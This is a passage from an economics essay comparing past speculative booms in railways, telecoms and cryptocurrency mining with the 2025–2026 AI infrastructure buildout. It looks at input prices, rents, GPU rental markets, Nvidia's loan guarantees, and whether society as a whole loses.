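An investment may not have been worth its cost even if it left behind cheap, useful assets. Suppose customers get $60 million of value over the life of the $100 million network. If a new owner buys it for $20 million and collects $20 million from customers, the owner earns a fair return and customers are $40 million better off. But the network still consumed $100 million of resources to produce $60 million of value. An investment can also be worthwhile despite low profits, as this one would have been if customers had got $150 million of value from the network.

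What would have happened without the bubble also matters. Suppose companies could have waited five years and built the same network for $60 million with better equipment. At 5 percent interest, they would need to set aside only $47 million at the start. Building early therefore costs an extra $53 million, which is worthwhile only if the first five years of service are worth at least that much. That is plausible if the network is busy but unlikely if most of the fibre is unused.

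The evidence from railways is inconclusive. *Early British Railway System/Casson Counterfactual* (2016) calls Britain's network "admittedly wasteful" but concludes that more government planning in the 1840s would probably have made it even less efficient. The growth in traffic shows that people wanted railways, but not that Britain gained from building so many at once or that a slower programme would have left the country without them.

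### Cryptocurrency mining and electricity bills

Bitcoin miners race to solve a computing puzzle, and the winner receives new coins. When more machines join, the software makes the puzzle harder, so extra machines do not produce extra coins. In 2018 miners competed for about 1,800 coins a day, worth almost $5 billion a year at $7,500 each. Rivals for a prize may together spend nearly its full value. If the price of a coin doubles, miners can afford twice as much electricity. Some of this spending is useful, because it makes the record of transactions expensive to falsify.

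Benetton, Compiani and Morse (2023), in *When cryptomining comes to town*, studied how cryptocurrency mining affected other electricity users in New York State outside New York City and Long Island. To isolate the effect of mining, they used the price of Bitcoin, which affects how much electricity miners want but should have little direct effect on how much a household or a bakery uses. Comparing electricity use with electricity prices would not separate the effect of mining from that of the weather, because a cold month raises both. When the price of Bitcoin rose by 10 percent, the wholesale price of electricity rose by about 1.4 percent.

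Households hardly reduced their consumption. A 10 percent rise in the price of electricity cut it by between 0.7 and 2.8 percent, depending on the method. Benetton and colleagues then calculated what customers would have paid without mining:

| | Extra cost per customer each year | Total each year |
|---|---|---|
| Households | $88 | $204 million |
| Small businesses | $168 | $92 million |

The household figure is about 7 percent of an average bill. Towns with mines collected almost $40 million more in taxes, which offset about 14 percent of the combined loss. But higher prices spread through the grid, so people in towns without mines could pay more and receive none of the tax revenue.

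The remaining loss of about $257 million is a loss to customers, not to the economy as a whole. Benetton and colleagues estimate that electricity producers' profits rose by $62 million or more, applying a 15 percent profit margin to as much as $415 million in extra revenue. That lower bound is probably far too low, because nearly all of the extra money households pay for electricity they were already buying is rent.

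The estimated price effect may also be too large. By the same relationship, Bitcoin's rise from about $600 in 2016 to $7,500 in 2018 would make wholesale electricity about 44 percent more expensive. Kay and colleagues attribute a nationwide increase of only 2 to 6 percent to all data centres, and the New York study found mines in just 15 communities. Unusually tight local supply may explain the difference, but Bitcoin also peaked in January 2018, during a very cold winter. The study controls for temperature in several ways, but they may miss some of the effect of cold weather on the price of the gas that power plants burn.

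The evidence from the city of Plattsburgh is more direct. Electricity use by its businesses rose by almost 150 percent in January 2018, while use in the neighbouring town of Peru followed its usual seasonal pattern. Plattsburgh had to buy extra power at higher rates, and mining added nearly $10 to a household's bill that month. The city then banned new mining operations for 18 months, and its electricity use returned to a pattern like Peru's.

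Chinese provinces fixed electricity prices, so demand from miners could cause shortages but not raise prices. Benetton and colleagues compared 52 inland cities that had cryptocurrency mines with others that did not. After miners arrived, fixed investment fell by 19 percent and wages by 10 percent. If this happened because factories could not get enough power, the harm came from rationing at a fixed price. The effects are very large, however, and miners may have chosen cities that had spare power because local industry was weakening. The two groups of cities followed similar trends beforehand, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

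### Graphics cards

Bitcoin miners use specialised machines, but until September 2022 people mined Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, mainly with graphics cards designed for PC games. Nvidia's GTX 1070 card, launched at $379, often sold for around $700 in early 2018. Its RTX 3080, launched at $699 in 2020, sold for more than $1,500 on resale sites in the spring of 2021.

Mining explains the first increase better than the second. By 2021, people who had spent much of the pandemic at home were also buying gaming PCs, and chip factories were at capacity. But card prices fell after cryptocurrency prices dropped in 2018 and again in 2022, which suggests that mining contributed to both increases.

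Gamers paid more or kept their old cards. Nvidia did not raise its recommended prices to match the market, so much of the rent went to shops, card makers and resellers. Some resellers used software to buy cards as soon as they went on sale. In 2021 Nvidia also began limiting how fast some new cards could mine, to leave more of them for gamers. When mining became unprofitable, gamers could buy miners' used cards cheaply. Specialised Bitcoin machines cannot be reused in this way, but some mining companies have converted their sites to AI data centres because the power connections are valuable.

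### Which booms fit the pattern

Cryptocurrency mining fits the pattern fully. Miners' demand could double much faster than anyone could build power plants or chip factories, and people with no part in the boom paid higher prices. Mining also wasted real resources, because miners as a group used more electricity without producing more coins.

The railway mania and the telecoms boom each fit the pattern only in part. In the railway mania, land and credit came closest, but builders could hire unemployed people, and the price of iron collapsed two years before construction peaked. In the telecoms boom, spectrum earned a large scarcity rent, but the fibre shortage was brief, and the price change that affected most people was the later fall in the cost of bandwidth.

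## Does AI spending fit the pattern?

The claim that AI spending fits the pattern of a wasteful speculative boom has five premises:

1. The buildout uses inputs that other buyers also need and whose supply responds slowly.
2. Its demand raises the prices those buyers pay.
3. The owners of the inputs keep much of the extra money as rent.
4. The spending is speculative.
5. Society as a whole loses, and money does not merely move from buyers to owners.

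The fifth could be false even if the first four are true, because a speculative purchase can turn out to be worth more than what it displaced.

### Shared inputs, higher prices and rent

Suppliers do expand, sometimes quickly. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) describes a shortage of data-centre space that slowed the buildout in 2025 but had eased considerably by early 2026. Chip production then became the main limit, and by the middle of the year financing was becoming another. But when one shortage eases, AI companies can bid more for the next scarce input. Memory output grew by about a quarter in a year when prices almost quadrupled, and most of the new factories will not open before 2028. The first premise therefore holds for memory over the next year or two, and for electricity in crowded regions.

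Prices have also risen for reasons other than AI. The Iran war and the US deficit pushed up interest rates, PJM's planning errors raised the price of capacity, and PC makers are stocking up on memory. AI is still the best explanation for the rise in memory prices. Its effect on electricity prices is large in some regions and small in others, and the size of its effect on credit is uncertain.

Whether the third premise holds also depends on the input. About 93 percent of Micron's extra revenue became profit, and most of that profit is rent. Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data centres in its latest quarter, but part of its profit is a return on research. Electricians receive a rent when their pay doubles, while much of what utilities spend on new lines goes to copper and steel.

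### What AI developers earn and lose

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its customers therefore covered a little under half of its costs, and investors covered the rest. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

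Some of OpenAI's spending goes to research for future models, so these losses do not mean that it loses money on each customer. But the return on that research is speculative because it depends on future demand.

Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft look safer because cloud customers are already paying them, but some of that income is speculative too because it comes from AI developers. OpenAI, for example, signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon in November 2025, and it can pay only if its revenue grows or its investors keep supplying money.

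### Storm's sceptical case

In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, Storm (2025) argues that the boom must end badly because revenue will not cover the investment, companies will borrow heavily against chips that may be obsolete within two or three years, suppliers cannot build the planned data centres in time, and larger models will not become reliable enough for important work.

Storm cites a calculation by the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz that OpenAI would need revenue of $983 billion in 2030 to support $1.4 trillion of planned infrastructure at its target profit margins. Starting from $50 billion, its revenue would have to roughly double every year for four years. A less demanding estimate, from JPMorgan, is that the whole industry would need revenue of $650 billion a year indefinitely to earn a 10 percent return on the investment expected through 2030.

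One of Storm's figures makes demand look much weaker than it was. Storm calculates 5 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users as about 4 million subscribers, but it is 40 million. At $20 a month each, those 40 million would pay $9.6 billion a year, over three times what Storm thinks OpenAI earned from all paying ChatGPT users.

Storm's argument that the models are unreliable has held up worst. It relies partly on a 2025 study by Apple researchers, who found that leading models failed at a simple disc-moving puzzle even when given the method. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Storm's forecast that more computing would bring little further improvement looks wrong.

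Better models do not guarantee profits, though. If several companies have them, competition passes much of the benefit to customers. So Storm could be right that investors will lose money despite being wrong about what AI can do.

The argument about construction partly weakens the argument about revenue. If shortages of transformers and electricians delay new data centres for years, less computing capacity will be for sale, and the owners of existing data centres can charge more. Storm's two predictions are most compatible if companies buy chips long before they have power for them. The chips would then age in storage or half-used buildings.

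### Processors are scarce, but for how long?

Rental prices give the best evidence of unmet demand. Many companies rent processors from a "neocloud", a smaller cloud company that specialises in AI. Nishball and colleagues found in July 2026 that few neoclouds still offered one-year rentals, and that some asked customers to pay in full in advance. CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) reports that, on one index, the rent of Nvidia's B200 processor rose from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour in the three months to early December. Another index showed a smaller rise.

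Some reports suggest that the shortage is easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in November. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, from the same outlet, cites brokers who said some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic handed back processors and that SpaceX, which rents out computing from its own data centres, cut the price of Nvidia's Blackwell processors from $15.50 an hour to about $11. That is still above the index for the B200, which is a Blackwell processor. Some of the surplus may also come from new limits on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips abroad, and that part would be weak evidence of a fall in American demand.

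Even a severe shortage of processors would not prove that the investment will pay off, because investors may be funding part of the demand. Suppose a developer receives $100 from users of its AI services and $100 from investors, and spends all $200 renting processors. If the investors stop, its demand for processors falls by half, even though no users have left. The proportions in OpenAI's accounts are roughly the same.

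User spending is therefore a better test, and the result in November was mixed. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that paid use rose by 79 percent in one month while the average price fell by 39 percent, so spending rose by only 8 percent, compared with 40 percent in October. One month may be unusual, but *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) quotes an economist at the payments company Ramp who finds that the businesses using AI most are also slowing their spending fastest. They can do much of their work with cheap models.

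Phillips concludes that the cost of providing AI increasingly exceeds what companies can charge for it, but the two prices alone cannot establish that, because newer software produces more tokens per hour of processor time. If a developer pays 40 percent more for a processor, as the B200 index implies, and receives 39 percent less per token, it needs about 2.3 times as many tokens per hour to earn the same margin. Efficiency gains of that size are possible over a year but hard to achieve within a few months.

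### What long contracts reveal

Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion and can bring in $40 billion a year. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares these figures with the contracts that data-centre builders have disclosed. The last column excludes running costs and assumes that the price lasts.

| Length of contract | Yearly revenue per megawatt | Years to recover $50 million |
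|---|---|---|
| 3–6 months | About $40 million | 1.3 |
| 3 years | More than $20 million | Less than 2.5 |
| 5 years | $9.7–18.7 million | 2.7–5.2 |

Customers pay Huang's price only on contracts they can leave within months. Nvidia's own contract with the neocloud IREN is at the top of the range for five-year contracts. The other contracts that Cape Fear Advisors lists, from IREN and the neocloud Nscale, average $9.7 million and $13.45 million a year. At $9.7 million, five years of revenue would roughly equal the cost of the site and leave nothing for operating costs.

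Some of these contracts may date from before rents rose, which would exaggerate the difference. Nishball and colleagues compare prices at the same time for the same processor, Nvidia's GB300, which rented for about $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract and $4.00 on a six-year contract. If both prices reflect the same expectations, they imply an expected average rent of about $3.45 an hour in years two to six. The true expectation may be somewhat higher, because a neocloud will accept a lower rent in return for a secure income.

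One would expect a large fall in a quasi-rent. The fall need not bankrupt companies that planned for it, but it endangers those that borrowed on the assumption that today's rents would last.

### Who lends, and on what security

Nishball and colleagues forecast that AI debt will grow from hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025 to about $7.1 trillion in 2029, more than half the size of the market for American mortgage-backed debt. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells data and advice to lenders, so it would benefit if lenders believed the forecast.

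So far, most lenders have avoided betting on AI demand. They want a customer with a strong credit rating to promise payment for about five years, whether or not it uses the processors. The neocloud CoreWeave paid 5.9 percent on a loan backed by such a promise from Meta. Investors wanted about 10 percent on CoreWeave's ordinary bonds, which depend on its own success. By November they wanted 15 to 16 percent, according to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). Lenders who bear the risk of future demand therefore consider the business highly speculative.

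Meta and the other large companies cannot guarantee trillions of dollars of debt, so Nvidia has begun to do it. In its programme for neoclouds, Nvidia promises to rent processors at an agreed price if nobody else will, usually for six years. In return it takes a share of any higher rent. Nishball and colleagues give an example with a guaranteed price of $3.68 an hour in the first year and a 40 percent share for Nvidia:

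- If a customer pays $6.75, the neocloud keeps $5.52 and Nvidia receives $1.23.
- If customers will pay only $3.00, Nvidia rents the processor for $3.68 and loses 68 cents an hour even if it can rent it out again.

The guaranteed price is high enough for the neocloud to repay its loan but leaves it little or no profit. Banks lend 70 to 80 percent of the equipment's value and want the guaranteed income, after running costs, to be at least 1.3 times the loan payments.

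Nvidia could have to pay up to $118 billion on all its guarantees, but only if its partners defaulted (International Business Times, *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion*, 2026). Of this, $105 billion relates to a campus in Ohio for OpenAI. That guarantee starts only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, and OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia's equipment there (Technopolis News, *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply*, 2026). As of October 25, Nvidia had paid nothing on the guarantees (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25*, 2026). Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

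### Is the demand circular?

Suppliers also finance AI companies by buying their shares. In September 2025 Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to lease millions of Nvidia's chips. AMD, a rival chip maker, instead gave OpenAI the right to buy 10 percent of AMD for a penny a share. Storm compares these deals with the circular financing of the late 1990s.

Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it on processors that cost Nvidia $4 billion to make. Nvidia records $10 billion of sales, but in effect it has spent $4 billion in cash on shares in the developer. This may be a very good investment, but the sales are not evidence that anyone outside the industry wants the computing.

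Supplier finance can still be useful. Nvidia understands the market for processors better than most banks, and its guarantees let neoclouds serve start-ups that need processors for less than a year. A supplier that shares the losses also has a reason to turn down bad projects.

The weakness of the guarantees is that Nvidia would have to pay when demand for computing fell, which is also when its sales would fall. The guarantees also give neoclouds a minimum income, much like the price floor in He and Kondor's model, and so encourage them to build more. Unlike a government, Nvidia would bear the direct cost of setting that minimum too high. But households and laptop makers would have to compete for electricity and memory with companies that could not have borrowed on their own.

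The fourth premise therefore holds for much of the buildout, especially the part that loss-making developers and neoclouds will use. It is weaker for data centres that profitable companies build for existing customers. The premise can be true whether or not the speculation is foolish. An investor who expects AI to keep improving quickly can reasonably accept a high chance of loss.

### How long chips, buildings and power plants keep their value

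Alphabet expects to use its servers and networking equipment for six years. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, by the technology lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar, argues that AI chips lose their economic value sooner. Nvidia usually replies that a chip too old for training the best models can still run existing ones. Kshirsagar doubts that there are enough buyers for so many used chips, and points out that the hourly rent for Nvidia's H100 had fallen from over $8 to $2.10 by December 2025.

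Kshirsagar thinks this price barely covered operating costs. That seems exaggerated. If a processor and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, electricity costs about 12 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. At Van Nieuwerburgh's construction costs, the processor's share of the building adds roughly 20 cents. Staff and maintenance add to this, but much of the $2.10 was left to pay for the chip.

A stronger point is that an old chip uses power that a new one could use more profitably. Suppose an old chip earns $2 an hour after electricity, and a new one that draws the same power earns $9 but costs $6 an hour to own. Replacing the old chip raises the owner's income from $2 to $3 an hour, so the owner retires it even though it still works. If a shortage raises the cost of owning a new chip to $8 an hour, replacing the old one would leave only $1, so the owner keeps it.

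A shortage of new chips therefore extends the useful life of old ones, while a shortage of power shortens it. This may help explain why processor rents rose in 2026, after Kshirsagar was writing, as chip production replaced data-centre space as the main limit. The situation could reverse if chip supply outgrows the data centres available to house it, a concern CFi.CN notes, and the oldest chips would then be retired first.

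How long servers last matters to investors because, on Epoch AI's figures, a lifespan of only three years would raise a data centre's yearly cost by about half.

Buildings last much longer, and owners can use some of them for ordinary computing. Their power connections may keep most of their value, as some cryptocurrency miners' connections did. Power plants and lines last for decades, but only some would have other customers. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* quotes Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School, who expects much of the local equipment serving a closed data centre to be unnecessary. He thinks new power plants could serve other customers if there was demand, and that long-distance lines would be useful in many circumstances.

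The fibre glut left cheap capacity that lasted for decades. An AI glut would leave less, because most of the money goes on equipment that ages quickly. Kshirsagar doubts that cheap three-year-old chips would help newcomers challenge large companies that can afford new ones. The older chips could still help universities and small firms that do not need the fastest models.

### What a crash would do to input prices

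Memory prices would probably fall furthest. Micron could cover its production costs even if prices fell by 80 percent, so output would shrink little at first. With a supply elasticity of 0.16 and a demand elasticity of 0.5, the formula given earlier implies that prices would fall by about 30 percent if total demand fell by 20 percent at the old price. New factories opening in 2027 and 2028 would push prices down further. Laptop buyers would gain, memory makers would lose their quasi-rent, and AI companies with fixed-price contracts might have to keep paying for memory they did not need.

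Processor rents would fall too, and borrowing could make the fall worse. Lichtenberg and Kumar warn that many loans use chips as collateral, so a default could put used chips on the market and reduce the value of the collateral behind other loans. This is a collateral externality, as Dávila and Korinek describe. The effect should be weaker where lenders rely more on guaranteed income than on the chips' resale price. A neocloud whose income is 1.3 times its loan payments can lose 23 percent of that income and still pay. But if Meta or Nvidia could not honour its promises, many loans would fail together.

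Electricity customers pay more while demand is growing, and they could pay more again if data centres close, because fewer customers would share the cost of new equipment. The *Bulletin* reports that utilities plan to invest $1.4 trillion between 2025 and 2030, and that nearly 30 states have proposed or approved special rates for large users. Exit fees and minimum payments would shift some of the loss back to data-centre owners, if the owners could still pay.

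Shareholders would bear the largest losses. Gita Gopinath, formerly the IMF's chief economist, estimated that a crash like the one in 2000 could wipe out more than $20 trillion of American households' wealth. A fall in share prices does not itself destroy factories or skills, but the economy would lose output if households cut their spending and firms laid off workers who could not find other jobs. Safe borrowers such as governments might pay lower interest rates, while lenders could refuse loans to sound but risky companies.

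### Does society lose?

Large losses for investors would not settle the fifth premise. In the 100-unit example, the economy broke even at 59 percent of the expected value, while investors needed 71 percent. Storm treats a shortage of revenue as evidence of waste, but revenue excludes what users gain beyond what they pay. When the price of a token falls by 39 percent, a customer who spent $100 a month can buy the same service for $61 and keeps the $39 that the developer loses. People who use ChatGPT for free also gain.

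Pricing below cost can also cause waste. Suppose a task uses $1 worth of computing and a developer charges 60 cents to win market share. A customer who values the result at 70 cents will buy it, and 30 cents of value is lost. OpenAI's losses are consistent with such pricing but do not prove it, because they include research spending.

Storm and Ron Hetrick, a labour economist whom the *Bulletin* quotes, emphasise what else the money could have built. Storm names factories, roads, the electricity grid and social services. These are real opportunity costs, since an electrician cannot work on a data centre and a hospital at the same time. But AI companies that built fewer data centres would not necessarily have paid for hospitals instead. They might have returned the money to shareholders, who could have spent it on something less valuable. Comparing these uses also requires an estimate of what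 AI will be worth, including research results that others can use freely.

Harm is easier to establish in particular markets than for the buildout as a whole. Emissions, a less reliable grid, and power lines built in the wrong place because other customers pay for them are harmful whether or not AI succeeds. Households that cannot borrow may also suffer more from a temporary rise in electricity bills than generators gain. None of these harms depends on a crash, and policy can address most of them without limiting total AI spending. It is still unclear whether the buildout as a whole makes society poorer, because most of its benefits and many of its possible losses lie in the future.

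The table compares the main inputs.

| Input | Supply response | Main losers | Type of rent | Real inefficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Slow until new factories open, mostly from 2028 | Buyers of cheap PCs and phones | Mostly quasi-rent; market power may matter more later | Misallocation if AI demand proves mistaken; possibly unused reserves |
| AI processors | Growing fast, but dependent on TSMC and memory | Smaller AI companies | Monopoly rent, quasi-rent and a return on research | High markups that exclude some worthwhile uses |
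| Electricity | Several years; varies by region | Households and firms in crowded regions | Mostly quasi-rent on existing plants | Emissions, lower reliability and harm to households that cannot borrow |
| Local power lines | Utilities can build them, with delays for equipment | Other electricity customers | Little, apart from equipment makers' quasi-rent | Poor choice of sites; equipment left unused |
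| Credit | Months, but limited by saving and foreign lending | Home buyers and weaker firms | Higher returns for new lenders; size uncertain | Tax advantages for debt-financed equipment; possible forced sales |
| Electricians | Weeks from other regions; four to five years to train | Home buyers and smaller builders | Quasi-rent | Little direct evidence; fewer instructors may delay training |
| Leading AI researchers | Years, and experience with large models is scarce | Universities and smaller firms | Ricardian rent on exceptional ability | Possibly less teaching and open research |
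| Sites with power and fibre | Several years to connect new sites | Competing land users | Ricardian rent on location, partly temporary | Noise; speculative requests for grid connections |
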